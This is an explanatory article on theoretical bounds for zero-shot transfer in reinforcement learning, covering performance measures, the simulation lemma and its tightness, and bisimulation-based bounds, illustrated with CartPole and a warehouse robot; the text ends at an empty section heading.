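# How much pre-training on source tasks can help zero-shot performance in reinforcement learning: theoretical bounds and their limits

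## What does it mean to train on some tasks and be tested zero-shot on others?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the classical setting, the agent trains and performs in the same environment. This is seldom possible in practice. For example, a robot may learn in a simulator and then work in a real warehouse, or a heating controller may learn in one building and then run another. In such cases the agent trains on some tasks, the source tasks, and must then do well on target tasks it has never practised.

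Experiments measure a particular agent's zero-shot performance on a particular benchmark. Theorems are meant to give more general lower and upper bounds on how well an agent can do on the target task, given how similar the source and target tasks are or how many source tasks it trained on. These bounds depend a good deal on how performance is defined, and researchers don't all define it the same way.

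### A task and a family of tasks

CartPole, a standard toy problem, illustrates the main ideas. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. The episode ends when the pole tilts too far, the cart leaves its allowed stretch of track, or 500 steps have passed.

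Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A CartPole state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

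A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Under a memoryless policy the action depends on the current state alone, while under a history-dependent policy it may depend on everything the agent has seen so far in the episode. The value of a policy, written V or J, is the total reward it collects on average:

J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{H−1}],

where H, the horizon, is the number of steps in an episode. In CartPole H is 500, so every value lies between 0 and 500.

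Many theorems instead use a discounted total, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. A reward of 1 on every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, that sum is 100, and a perfect 500-step run of CartPole totals 99.3 rather than 500. The two scales are easy to confuse, and a single paper can use both. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) train their CartPole agents with γ = 0.99 but score them by undiscounted reward.

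If the pole length and cart mass vary, each pair of values gives a slightly different MDP, because the same push moves a heavy cart less and a short pole topples faster. The pair is the context, c, and the whole family of MDPs is a contextual MDP. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the model, using the example of website visitors whose age, location and device affect how they respond. This context is hidden, so the site has to infer it from behaviour, and it stays the same throughout an episode. Most later work also keeps the context fixed within an episode but doesn't require it to be hidden. The benchmark collection *CARL* (2021) sets the pole length to 0.5 and the cart mass to 1 by default, and lets a user vary each over a hundredfold range. The context can also be something other than a physical quantity, such as the number used to generate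 a level in a video game.

### What may change, and what the agent may do about it

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state the general problem most fully in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a contextual MDP and choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing. The agent may interact with the training tasks for a fixed number of steps or episodes, and its objective is to maximize expected reward on the test tasks.

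Contexts can differ in their dynamics, reward, observations or starting states. In CartPole, a longer pole changes the dynamics, a bonus for keeping the cart in the middle of the track changes the reward, and replacing the four exact numbers with a camera image changes the observations. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the first two with a thermostat agent trained to hold a home at 22°C. Having it hold the home at 18°C changes the reward, while having it hold 22°C in an office block changes the dynamics. Of the 55 benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. They attribute this largely to convenience, since it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulator than to make its physics adjustable.

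The distribution of tasks may also change between training and testing. Mráz and Biedenkapp trained CartPole agents on pole lengths from 0.35 to 0.75 metres and tested them on sixteen lengths. Four were within the training range, and the other twelve were either much shorter (0.06 to 0.12 metres) or longer (0.92 to 1.32 metres). When the length stayed constant within each training episode, agents that received it as an input averaged 429 points out of 500 across the sixteen lengths, and agents that didn't averaged 410. Each average covers both interpolation within the training range and extrapolation beyond it, which are different problems.

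Zero-shot deployment means using the agent on a target task with its parameters frozen. Jeen explains the term as "zero practice shots", meaning the agent has to handle the task within its first episode, whereas transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning usually allow several episodes in the new task. Kirk and colleagues rule out any further training in the test tasks and any data from them, for two reasons. Current agents often need too much experience, or behave too dangerously while they learn, to train after deployment. Some systems also need an expensive safety audit, which would have to be repeated after every update.

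An agent can still adapt its behavior to the target task when its parameters are frozen. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a controller receive the target's context as an input, so a cart with a sensor for pole length may use the reading. Kirk and colleagues also permit memory. If the cart responds sluggishly in the first few steps, the agent may use its memory of them to push differently for the rest of the episode, but it may not train further.

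"Zero-shot RL" has a second, narrower meaning. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), it refers to agents that first explore an environment without rewards and must then quickly find a good policy for whatever reward function they face at test time. In the usual version, the agent gets some information about the target from a set of states labelled with their rewards.

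### Measures that disagree

Suppose an agent with policy π has trained on a source task S and now faces a target task T. Let J(S, π) and J(T, π) be the policy's values on the two tasks, and let J*(T) be the best value any policy could achieve on T. Three quantities recur in the theory.

- The transfer loss is J(S, π) − J(T, π), the drop in the policy's own value when it moves.
- The zero-shot regret is J*(T) − J(T, π), the distance between the policy and the best possible on the target.
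- The training-test gap is the policy's mean value on the sampled training tasks minus its mean value over the whole distribution of tasks.

The next table uses invented values for three equally likely tasks: a standard cart, a cart with a long pole, and a heavy cart on which even the best policy drops the pole after 300 steps. The agent trained on the first two, and the transfer loss compares the standard cart with the heavy one.

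| Policy | Standard cart | Long pole | Heavy cart (target) | Transfer loss | Training-test gap | Zero-shot regret on target | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 460 | 260 | 220 | 70 | 40 | 400 |
| B | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| C | 350 | 350 | 290 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 330 |
| Best for each task | 500 | 500 | 300 | – | – | – | 433 |

Policy B has a perfect score on transfer loss and on the training-test gap, and it is plainly the worst of the three. It drops the pole after 200 steps everywhere, so it has nothing to lose by moving. Policy C comes closest to the best possible on the heavy cart. Policy A has the highest mean value and yet the largest transfer loss, most of which is no fault of the policy. The transfer loss always splits into parts:

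transfer loss = [J*(S) − J*(T)] + regret on T − regret on S.

For policy A this is 200 + 40 − 20 = 220. The 200 is there only because the heavy cart is a harder task. The transfer loss can be negative when the target is easier than the source.

Kirk and colleagues similarly object that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a training-test gap of zero. They still consider the gap useful alongside test performance, because someone who deploys an agent may prefer a predictable result to a higher but less certain one. Cho and colleagues, who work with the transfer loss, likewise warn that a small loss "does not certify absolute performance at the target". They choose it because measuring it requires only runs of the policy they already have. Measuring regret requires the best value on every target, and finding that would mean solving the tasks that zero-shot deployment is meant to avoid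 solving.

"Optimal" also has two meanings, since a policy can be optimal on average or optimal in each task. If A, B and C were the only policies allowed, A would be optimal on average because it has the highest expected value over the distribution. But on each of the three carts, it scores lower than a policy made for that cart. A policy that is optimal in each task would score 500, 500 and 300. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for this stricter sense and points out that such a policy may not exist. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) observes that agents that don't know which environment they are in have to learn behaviour that works well on average but is often suboptimal in individual environments.

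Benjamins and colleagues tried to measure this regret on CartPole. They drew 64 pole lengths at random between 0.25 and 0.75 and trained one general agent on all of them without revealing the length. As a stand-in for the best possible value, they trained a separate specialist on each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished around 40% fewer episodes. The specialists may fall short of the optimum, in which case the true regret is larger than measured. The agents were tested on the training lengths, so the shortfall comes from making one policy serve many tasks, not from meeting new ones.

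The literature calls several of these quantities "the generalisation gap". Kirk and colleagues define it as the value on the training set minus the value on the test set. Cho and colleagues note that earlier papers used the name for what is called the transfer loss here. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) defines zero-shot regret on a held-out task, then describes its result as a bound on the generalisation gap. Benjamins and colleagues use "optimality gap" for regret averaged over the distribution, which is 33 points for policy A. The name doesn't reliably show which quantity a theorem bounds, and a theorem that keeps one of them small may leave another large, as policy B shows.

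### Two kinds of guarantee

Training on source tasks does not necessarily help with a target task just because both belong to the same contextual MDP. Kirk and colleagues do not prove this, but they find it easy to imagine families of tasks in which success on the training tasks does not help with the next one. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the tasks are related, and theorists mostly use one of two.

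The first is similarity. If the target is close to a source task, by some measure of distance between tasks, then a policy will perform similarly on both. Hidaoui and colleagues use this argument to explain why variety in training helps, because with more source tasks, one is more likely to be near the target. A similarity guarantee covers a particular target, however the tasks were chosen. The difficulty is finding a distance that reflects the differences between tasks that affect the policy's performance.

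The second assumption, sampling, is that source and target tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. The source tasks are like the random sample of voters in an opinion poll. Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, uses this design, with a standard protocol of training on 200 levels and testing on the full distribution. A sampling guarantee does not require a measure of distance between tasks, but it covers only average performance over the distribution, not performance on any single level. It also usually allows a small probability of failure in case the sample is unrepresentative.

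Benjamins and colleagues trained a CartPole agent on 64 random pole lengths, so a sampling guarantee could limit how far its mean score would drop on new lengths from the same range. It could not do so for Mráz and Biedenkapp's 1.32-metre pole, which is outside their training range. Strictly, it does not cover their tests inside the range either, because they trained on seven evenly spaced lengths rather than random ones. A similarity guarantee could in principle cover tests both inside and outside the training range, though it might be very weak for the long pole.

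Guarantees of either kind take the form of bounds. An upper bound on the transfer loss limits how far a policy's score can drop from source to target. If a policy scores 480 on the source and the bound is 40, it will score at least 440 on the target. Since no CartPole policy can exceed 500, its regret there is at most 60. Such upper bounds are usually worst-case statements. They hold for every pair of tasks that meets the assumptions, so they may be far above the actual loss on a real cart.

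A lower bound shows that for some family of tasks, every policy of the permitted kind, or every training method, falls short by at least a certain amount. It does not show that CartPole is such a family. When an upper and a lower bound match, the upper bound is tight, meaning that no one can improve it without a further assumption.

An upper bound can also be vacuous, meaning true but useless. For example, a theorem that limits the transfer loss on CartPole to 2,000 points is correct, but it rules nothing out because a policy can lose at most 500 points.

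## How much can a policy lose when the environment changes a little?

The most basic similarity guarantee is the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a fixed policy's value can differ between two tasks. The bound depends on the number of steps in an episode and on how much the tasks' rewards and transition probabilities differ. It doesn't depend on how the agent learned the policy.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, state the lemma for tasks in which the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. (CartPole fits this scale if each step earns 1/500 instead of 1.) The source task S and the target task T have the same states, actions and starting state. At every state and for every action, their rewards differ by at most ξ_r, and their next-state distributions differ by at most ξ_tr in total variation distance. Then every policy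 π satisfies

|J(S, π) − J(T, π)| ≤ H(ξ_r + ξ_tr).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose a warehouse robot's wheels slip on 2% of steps in the simulator and 2.1% of steps in the real building, and a slip has the same effects in both. The probability of any event on the next step then differs by at most 0.001, so ξ_tr = 0.001. If one wet patch in the building raises the slip rate there to 5%, ξ_tr rises to 0.03, because ξ_tr is the largest distance at any state.

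### The proof

The proof first compares the probabilities of whole episodes on the two tasks, then converts the difference into reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives two versions of the lemma. One bounds the difference in value by the distance between the two distributions of episodes, and the other breaks the difference in value down into the errors in transitions and rewards at each step. The comparison of episodes below follows an induction in *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003).

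Run the policy on each task and record the states and actions of the first t steps. Let P_t(h) be the probability of a history h on the source, and Q_t(h) its probability on the target. The total variation distance between them is

D_t = ½ Σ_h |P_t(h) − Q_t(h)|.

D₀ is 0 because both tasks start in the same state. Now extend the history by one step. Let x stand for the next action and the state it leads to, and let p(x|h) and q(x|h) be the probabilities of x on the source and the target. Given the same history, the policy picks its action in the same way on both tasks, so p and q differ only through the transitions, by at most ξ_tr. For each h and x,

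|P_t(h) p(x|h) − Q_t(h) q(x|h)| ≤ |P_t(h) − Q_t(h)| p(x|h) + Q_t(h) |p(x|h) − q(x|h)|.

We sum this over all h and x, then halve it. The term with p(x|h) comes to D_t, because the probabilities of all possible x sum to 1. The other term comes to at most ξ_tr. So D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + ξ_tr, and after H steps D_H ≤ Hξ_tr. Each step adds a chance of at most ξ_tr that the two runs diverge. For the robot with ξ_tr = 0.001, the probability of any event in a 100-step episode, such as a late delivery, differs between simulator and building by at most 0.1.

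It remains to bring in the rewards. Let R_S and R_T be the total reward of an episode under the source's and the target's reward function, and let E_S and E_T be averages over the episodes that the policy produces on each task. Then

J(S, π) − J(T, π) = E_S[R_S − R_T] + (E_S[R_T] − E_T[R_T]).

The average E_S[R_S − R_T] compares two reward functions along the same episodes. The functions differ by at most ξ_r on each of H steps, so the average is at most Hξ_r. The difference in parentheses compares the averages of R_T over two distributions of episodes. Since R_T lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when R_T is 1 on the episodes that are more likely on the source and 0 on all others. It then equals D_H, which is at most Hξ_tr. Adding the two bounds gives the lemma. Swapping S and T gives the same bound in the other direction.

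Nothing here requires the policy to be memoryless. A policy that remembers the whole episode obeys the same bound.

The constants vary from paper to paper, partly because some authors, including Kakade and colleagues, use the L1 distance. It is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states, which is twice the total variation distance.

### From exploration to transfer

The original simulation lemma comes from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), a first version of which was presented at a conference in 1998. The paper introduces an exploration algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), which starts in a single unknown environment, counts what follows each action, and builds a model from the counts. The lemma states how accurate the model has to be for a policy's value in the model to be close to its value in the real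 environment. In a transfer problem, the source task takes the place of the model.

For N states, T steps and a maximum return of G, their result requires each transition probability to be accurate to within about (ε/(NTG))² for values to agree to within ε. With 1,000 states, 100 steps, an average reward between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the permitted error is one part in a trillion, up to a constant factor. The bound depends on N because the proof sets aside every path that crosses a very rare transition, and each state may have many such transitions.

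Kakade and colleagues wanted to handle very large or infinite state spaces, for which this condition is useless. They compared next-state distributions as a whole instead of entry by entry, so their bound doesn't depend on the number of states. If α limits both the reward error and the L1 distance between next-state distributions, the average reward over T steps changes by at most α(T + 1). In the same example, an α of about 0.001 is enough. Even if that error is spread evenly over 1,000 next states, each probability can still be off by one millionth.

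Several later papers also used the lemma to justify solving an approximate model in place of the true one. Malik and colleagues point out that these papers didn't deal directly with generalisation. The mathematics carries over unchanged, but an agent deployed zero-shot can't improve its model by collecting more data, as an exploring agent can, so it has to accept whatever difference there is between source and target.

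### How large the loss can really be

Suppose H = 100 and the rewards are identical, so ξ_r = 0. If ξ_tr = 0.001, the lemma limits one policy's loss to 0.1, so a policy that scores 0.9 on the source will score at least 0.8 on the target. If ξ_tr = 0.01, the limit is 1, which is the whole range of possible values. Over 100 steps, the lemma therefore guarantees nothing even for a simulator that gets every next-state probability right to within one percentage point.

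It is natural to suspect that the proof is wasteful. To some extent it is, but the growth with the horizon is real. Suppose the robot has to carry a glass for H steps and earns a single reward of 1 if the glass is intact at the end. In the simulator it never drops the glass. In the building it drops the glass with probability ξ on each step, whatever it does, and a broken glass stays broken. The next-state distributions differ by exactly ξ. The policy's value is 1 in the simulator and (1 − ξ)^H in the building, so the exact loss is

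1 − (1 − ξ)^H.

| Difference per step, ξ | Limit from the lemma, H = 100 | Exact loss with the glass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 2 (vacuous) | 0.87 |

The lemma is almost exact for small differences. For larger ones it overestimates the loss, but the true loss is also very large by then.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain where the excess comes from. The usual proof adds the full ξ_tr at every step, even for runs that have already diverged, so over a long episode the probabilities it adds sum to more than 1. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability that the two tasks still have in common. At least a fraction 1 − ξ_tr of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ξ_tr)^H is left at the end. If the rewards are identical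 and the total reward is between 0 and 1, the loss is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ξ_tr)^H. The glass example reaches that limit exactly, so the corrected bound is tight.

The correction keeps the bound from exceeding the largest possible loss, but it helps little when a simulator is off by 0.01 per step, since a loss of 0.63 is still possible. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better guarantees for simulators will have to come from changing what the simulator is trained to get right, because a sharper analysis of the lemma can't improve them much.

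The example is extreme, though. If a slip only delayed the robot by a second or two, the loss would be far smaller. This is one reason the lemma often overstates the loss in practice.

### From transfer loss to zero-shot regret

The robot with the glass has a transfer loss of 0.63, but its zero-shot regret is 0 because every policy drops the glass equally often. The lemma bounds the transfer loss, and it must be applied a second time to bound the regret.

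Suppose the agent's policy π is ε-optimal on the source, meaning that no policy scores more than ε higher there. Let π* be the best policy on the target. The regret splits into three differences:

J(T, π*) − J(T, π) = [J(T, π*) − J(S, π*)] + [J(S, π*) − J(S, π)] + [J(S, π) − J(T, π)].

The outer brackets each compare one policy on two tasks, so the lemma limits each of them to H(ξ_r + ξ_tr). The middle bracket compares two policies on the source, where π* can beat π by at most ε. Therefore

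zero-shot regret ≤ ε + 2H(ξ_r + ξ_tr).

With H = 100, ξ_r = 0, ξ_tr = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, the regret is at most 0.22. Even for a perfect source policy, this bound becomes vacuous at ξ_tr = 0.005, half the value at which the single-policy bound does.

The argument can apply the lemma to π*, an unknown policy that the agent has never run, only because the lemma holds for every policy at once. The doubling already appears in the 2003 paper, where Kakade and colleagues' guarantee for their exploration algorithm contains the term 2α(T + 1). Cho and colleagues prove a version that uses measured performance instead of closeness between the tasks' models. For a given set of controllers, they take the largest drop in score from source to target and the largest drop from target to source. A controller's regret on the target is at most its regret on the source plus these two drops. They measure regret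 against the best controller in the set, so a controller outside it might do much better.

The factor of 2 is also necessary. Suppose the robot can carry the glass down either of two corridors, each 100 steps long. In the simulator it drops the glass with probability 0.001 per step in both, so both are optimal, with a value of 0.905. The trained policy happens to use the left corridor. In the real building the probability is 0.002 per step on the left and 0 on the right, so no transition probability has changed by more than 0.001. The robot's policy now has a value of 0.819, while taking the right corridor has a value of 1, so the regret is 0.181 against a limit of 0.2. About half of the regret arises because the left corridor became worse, and the other half because the right one became better. If the drop probability is instead 0.01 per step in both corridors in the simulator, and 0.02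 on the left and 0 on the right in the real building, the regret is 0.87.

No amount of extra training in that simulator would help, because the two corridors are equally good there.

### Discounting and the squared horizon

Many papers discount future rewards and limit the reward of each step rather than the total. Cho and colleagues give the lemma in this form for a contextual MDP. Let φ be the distance between two contexts, such as the difference between two pole lengths. For each unit of φ, rewards change by at most L_r, and next-state distributions by at most L_p in L1 distance. No reward is larger than R_max in size. One policy's value then changes by at most φ times

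L_r/(1 − γ) + γ L_p R_max/(1 − γ)².

The proof looks one step ahead. Let Δ be the largest difference between the policy's values on the two tasks, over all states from which it might start. The immediate rewards differ by at most L_r φ. The future, which carries a discount of γ, can differ in two ways. The policy may land in a different state, which costs at most L_p φ R_max/(1 − γ), since no value is larger than R_max/(1 − γ) in size. Even if it lands in the same state, its value from there may differ by up to Δ. So

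Δ ≤ L_r φ + γ L_p φ R_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ.

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the result.

The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) enters the transition term squared, which looks much worse than the single factor of H in the earlier bound. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, so that an episode of 100 steps can earn up to 100. By step t, the two runs have parted ways with probability at most tξ, and from then on every remaining step can cost up to 1. Adding tξ over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1 gives

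ξH(H − 1)/2.

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which something can go wrong, and the other from the number of steps whose reward is then at risk. When the total reward is at most 1, a failure can reduce it by at most 1 no matter how early it happens, so the second factor disappears.

Much of the difference therefore comes from scale. With H = 100 and ξ = 0.001, the squared form allows a loss of 4.95 out of a possible 100, or about 5%, while the unsquared form allows a loss of 0.1 out of 1, or 10%. The unsquared form's percentage is larger because it has to cover tasks like carrying the glass, where all the reward comes at the end and even a late failure loses all of it. A robot that earns some reward on every step keeps what it earned before it failed.

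Discounted values behave similarly. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr state the usual lemma with half of Cho and colleagues' transition term, because values that cannot be negative span half the range. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. At a total variation distance of 0.001, the usual lemma allows a loss of 9.9, while the true worst case is 9.0. At a distance of 0.01, the lemma allows a loss of 99, while the true worst case is 49.7. The worst case occurs in a task that gives a reward of 1 on every step until an irrecoverable failure. Lobel and Parr interpret a discount of 0.99 as a 1% chance on each step that the episode ends. An added 1% chance of failure almost doubles the rate at which episodes end, so the value falls by about half.

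### What the lemma requires

The lemma requires the two tasks to have the same states and actions. Malik and colleagues, whose results also require this, mention self-driving cars in different countries, where traffic signs with the same meaning look different. The lemma would apply there only after a known procedure had translated the images into their meaning, and such a procedure usually has to be learned too. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) bounds the regret of transferring a policy between tasks with different states. It pairs up states and actions of the two tasks and measures the distance between states with a bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. The regret bound combines the distance between paired states, the mismatch between paired actions,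 and the policy's regret on the source task.

The distributions of starting states must also match, or at least be similar. Otherwise D₀ is not 0, and the bound includes some loss before the first step. In the discounted form, Cho and colleagues add L_μ R_max/(1 − γ) per unit of context distance, where L_μ measures how fast the distribution of starting states changes. This correction is added once and doesn't grow with each step, but it can still be large enough to make the bound vacuous. For example, two game levels with no starting state in common have starting distributions at a distance of 1, so the bound is vacuous before the agent moves. This is common, since most of the benchmarks that Kirk and colleagues catalogued vary the starting state.

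The lemma also assumes that the agent follows the same rule on both tasks, so Cho and colleagues exclude policies that take the context as an input. For example, a cart controller that senses pole length may push differently in the same state when the reading changes, and the lemma does not account for the effect of that change. Policies with memory satisfy the assumption, because identical histories lead to identical choices.

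The most demanding requirement is that the tasks be close at every state and for every action. To keep the regret of a perfect source policy below 0.1 over 100 steps, no next-state distribution may differ by more than 0.0005. This is hard to check even in the simplest case, where the only possible difference is a failure that never occurs in the simulator. To be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.0005, an engineer would need about 6,000 trials of one action in one state without a single failure. For 1,000-step episodes, the engineer would need about 60,000. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a milder version that replaces the worst case with an average over the states and actions the policy visits. This helps to limit the transfer loss of a policy the engineer already has, but it is less useful for regret because nobody knows which states the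 target's best policy would visit.

When tasks differ by much less than 1/H, any good policy for one is therefore good for all of them, so Malik and colleagues call generalisation trivial in that range. They also show that when the differences are of order 1/H, finding a single good policy for a family of tasks can take exponentially many queries.

Finally, the regret bound is small only if the source policy is already close to optimal. Suppose training reaches a score of 0.7 on a source task where the best possible score is 1. Then ε is 0.3, and the bound is at least 0.3 even if the target is identical to the source. With several source tasks, one can apply the bound to the one nearest the target, an idea that Hidaoui and colleagues build on. Then ε is the policy's regret on that task, which may be large even if the policy is optimal on average over all the source tasks.

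## When is the distance between environments a poor guide to the loss?

Lobel and Parr's corrected bound is exact for the robot with the glass, but the loss is smaller for most other pairs of tasks at the same distance, and zero for some. A sharper bound has to depend on something other than the largest difference in next-state probabilities, and every alternative requires knowing more about the policy, the target task or both.

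### States the policy never visits

Cho and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the distance is as large as possible but the loss is zero. Each task has a start state, a safe state and a third state that the agent can never reach. From the start, either action leads to the safe state, where the agent stays forever and earns 1 per step. The tasks differ only in their context, a number between 0 and 1 that determines what would happen in the third state. At context 0 the agent would move to the safe state, and at context 1 it would return to the start.

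At the two extremes, the next-state distributions in the third state do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1. With γ = 0.99, the usual lemma bounds the loss between these tasks at 9,900, and Lobel and Parr's version bounds it at 99. The actual loss is 0, because the policy's value is 99 in every task.

Bounds based on the distance between contexts also don't apply to this example. Around context 0.5, changing the context by 0.0002 changes the third state's transition probabilities by 0.01, and the rate of change is even higher for smaller moves. A bound of the form "constant times distance" needs a Lipschitz constant, and none exists here. Smooth dynamics are therefore sufficient for a small loss but not necessary.

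The remedy is to count a difference only as often as the policy meets it. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give an exact formula of this kind. Let V_S(s) and V_T(s) be the policy's values from state s on the source and the target, let a be the action it takes there, and let E_S and E_T average over the next state s′ on each task. Writing each value as the immediate reward plus the discounted future gives

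V_S(s) − V_T(s) = b(s, a) + γ E_T[V_S(s′) − V_T(s′)],

where

b(s, a) = r_S(s, a) − r_T(s, a) + γ (E_S[V_S(s′)] − E_T[V_S(s′)]).

The term b is the cost of taking a single step on the target and then returning to the source. The remaining term is the original difference again, one step later. Applying the equation to it repeatedly gives

transfer loss = E[b(s₀, a₀) + γ b(s₁, a₁) + γ² b(s₂, a₂) + …],

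where the states are those the policy visits on the target. A state it never visits adds nothing. Nor does a change in transitions, however large, if the new next states are worth as much as the old ones.

This gives a bound if the tasks have identical rewards, no discounting and a total reward between 0 and 1. Each b is then at most the total variation distance at that state, so the loss is at most the expected sum of these distances along the policy's path. The argument also works with the tasks swapped, so an engineer can use the visits on the source. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* uses this form.

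The warehouse robot's simulator is off by 0.001 on most of the floor and by 0.03 on one wet patch. Over 100 steps, the worst-case lemma applies the 0.03 error to every step, which gives a vacuous bound of 3 on the loss. If the robot crosses the patch on one step per run, the weighted bound is 99 × 0.001 + 0.03 = 0.129.

These weights are hard to know in advance because they depend on the policy that training produces. If training finds a shorter route that spends 20 steps on the patch, the bound rises to 0.68. A common substitute is to measure the simulator's error on data that another policy collected. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives such a bound, with an extra term for the difference between the two policies. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* instead takes the bound computed with the data's frequencies and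 multiplies it by a factor κ, chosen so that no combination of state and action is more than κ times as frequent under the trained policy as in the data. If the wet patch accounts for 1 in 10,000 steps in the data and 1 in 100 of the robot's, κ is at least 100.

The same paper calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the data must cover the states that policies not yet trained will visit. Its solution is to train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's error, so that it visits badly modelled states and collects more data there. On four control tasks, policies trained entirely in the resulting simulators scored close to the best possible in the real environment. When an ordinary reward-seeking agent collected the data, the policies failed on three of the four. But both methods took a million steps in the real environment to build the simulator, and a designer who can take that many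 steps already knows a great deal about the target.

The weighted bound still limits only the transfer loss. If a room that a robot never enters turns out to be a shortcut, the robot has no transfer loss, but it does have regret because it misses the shortcut.

### Differences that do not affect the value

Total variation distance doesn't measure how far the next state moves. In standard CartPole, the current state and the push determine the next state exactly, so each next-state distribution is a single point. Making the pole a millimetre longer moves that point slightly in almost every case. Because the two points differ, the distance is 1, the same as if the cart had jumped to the other end of the track. The lemma is therefore vacuous on CartPole for any change in pole length, even with weighting by visits.

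The Wasserstein distance avoids this. It is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a next state that shifts by 0.001 gives a distance of 0.001. If the policy's value changes by at most L points per unit of distance between states, each step adds at most L times the Wasserstein distance to the loss. With L = 100, a shift of 0.001 on each of 500 steps adds at most 50 points to the loss. But a useful L may not exist. A tiny change in the pole's angle can determine whether the policy is still able to keep the pole from falling, so the value can jump by hundreds of points between neighbouring states.

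Some differences are large by either measure but irrelevant. In an example from *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, a television plays static in the background. If the camera image is part of the state, a simulator without the static gets almost every next state wrong, but the static doesn't affect rewards or anything that leads to them.

Bisimulation metrics make relevance part of the distance between states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defined them for states of a single task, and *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* extends them to two. When both tasks have the same actions, a simple version of the distance between a source state s and a target state s′ is

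d(s, s′) = max over a of { |r_S(s, a) − r_T(s′, a)| + γ W_d(P_S(s, a), P_T(s′, a)) }.

Here P_S and P_T are the next-state distributions, and W_d is the Wasserstein distance with d as the distance between states. The definition is circular, but one can compute d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round compares immediate rewards, and each later round adds one more future step to the comparison. Two states that differ only in the static stay at distance 0 in every round.

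The best achievable values from s and s′ differ by at most d(s, s′). That alone would not make a policy transferable, since two tasks can have the same best value and require opposite actions. The transfer theorem therefore needs more. Let the agent treat each target state as its closest source state, and let D be the largest distance between such a pair. With suitably matched actions,

zero-shot regret ≤ [2D + (1 + γ) × (regret on the source)] / (1 − γ),

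where both regrets are the largest from any state.

The robot with the glass shows how much the division by 1 − γ costs. Suppose it earns 1 per step while the glass is intact, never drops it on the source, and drops it with probability 0.01 per step on the target. With γ = 0.99, an intact glass on the source and a broken one on the target are 100 apart, because the rewards differ by 1 forever. The distance between the two intact states satisfies

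d = 0.99 × (0.99 d + 0.01 × 100),

so d = 49.7, which is exactly the true transfer loss. The regret bound then multiplies this by 200 and allows a regret of about 9,950 on a scale of 100. The simulation lemma allows 198, and the true regret is still 0. The term for the source policy is just as severe. If that policy falls short of the best by half a point from some state, it adds 99.5.

When the tasks share their states, the largest distance between matching states never exceeds the lemma's limit on the transfer loss. But even for a perfect source policy, the regret bound is tighter than the lemma's only if that distance is less than 1 − γ times that limit (1% of it here). This can happen when most differences between the tasks are irrelevant, as with the static.

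The bound may not need to divide by 1 − γ. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity* tested it on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, using 100 pairs of tasks at each of γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In every trial, the true regret was no more than twice the largest distance, without the division. At γ = 0.9, that limit is a tenth of the proven bound. There is no proof that it always holds, and an earlier measure without a proof fell below the true regret in some of the same tests.

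A distance of 0 also doesn't mean that a trained network will ignore the static. The theorem covers a policy that does well in every source state or can translate each target state into a familiar source state. A network trained without static may do neither.

### The cost of computing these distances

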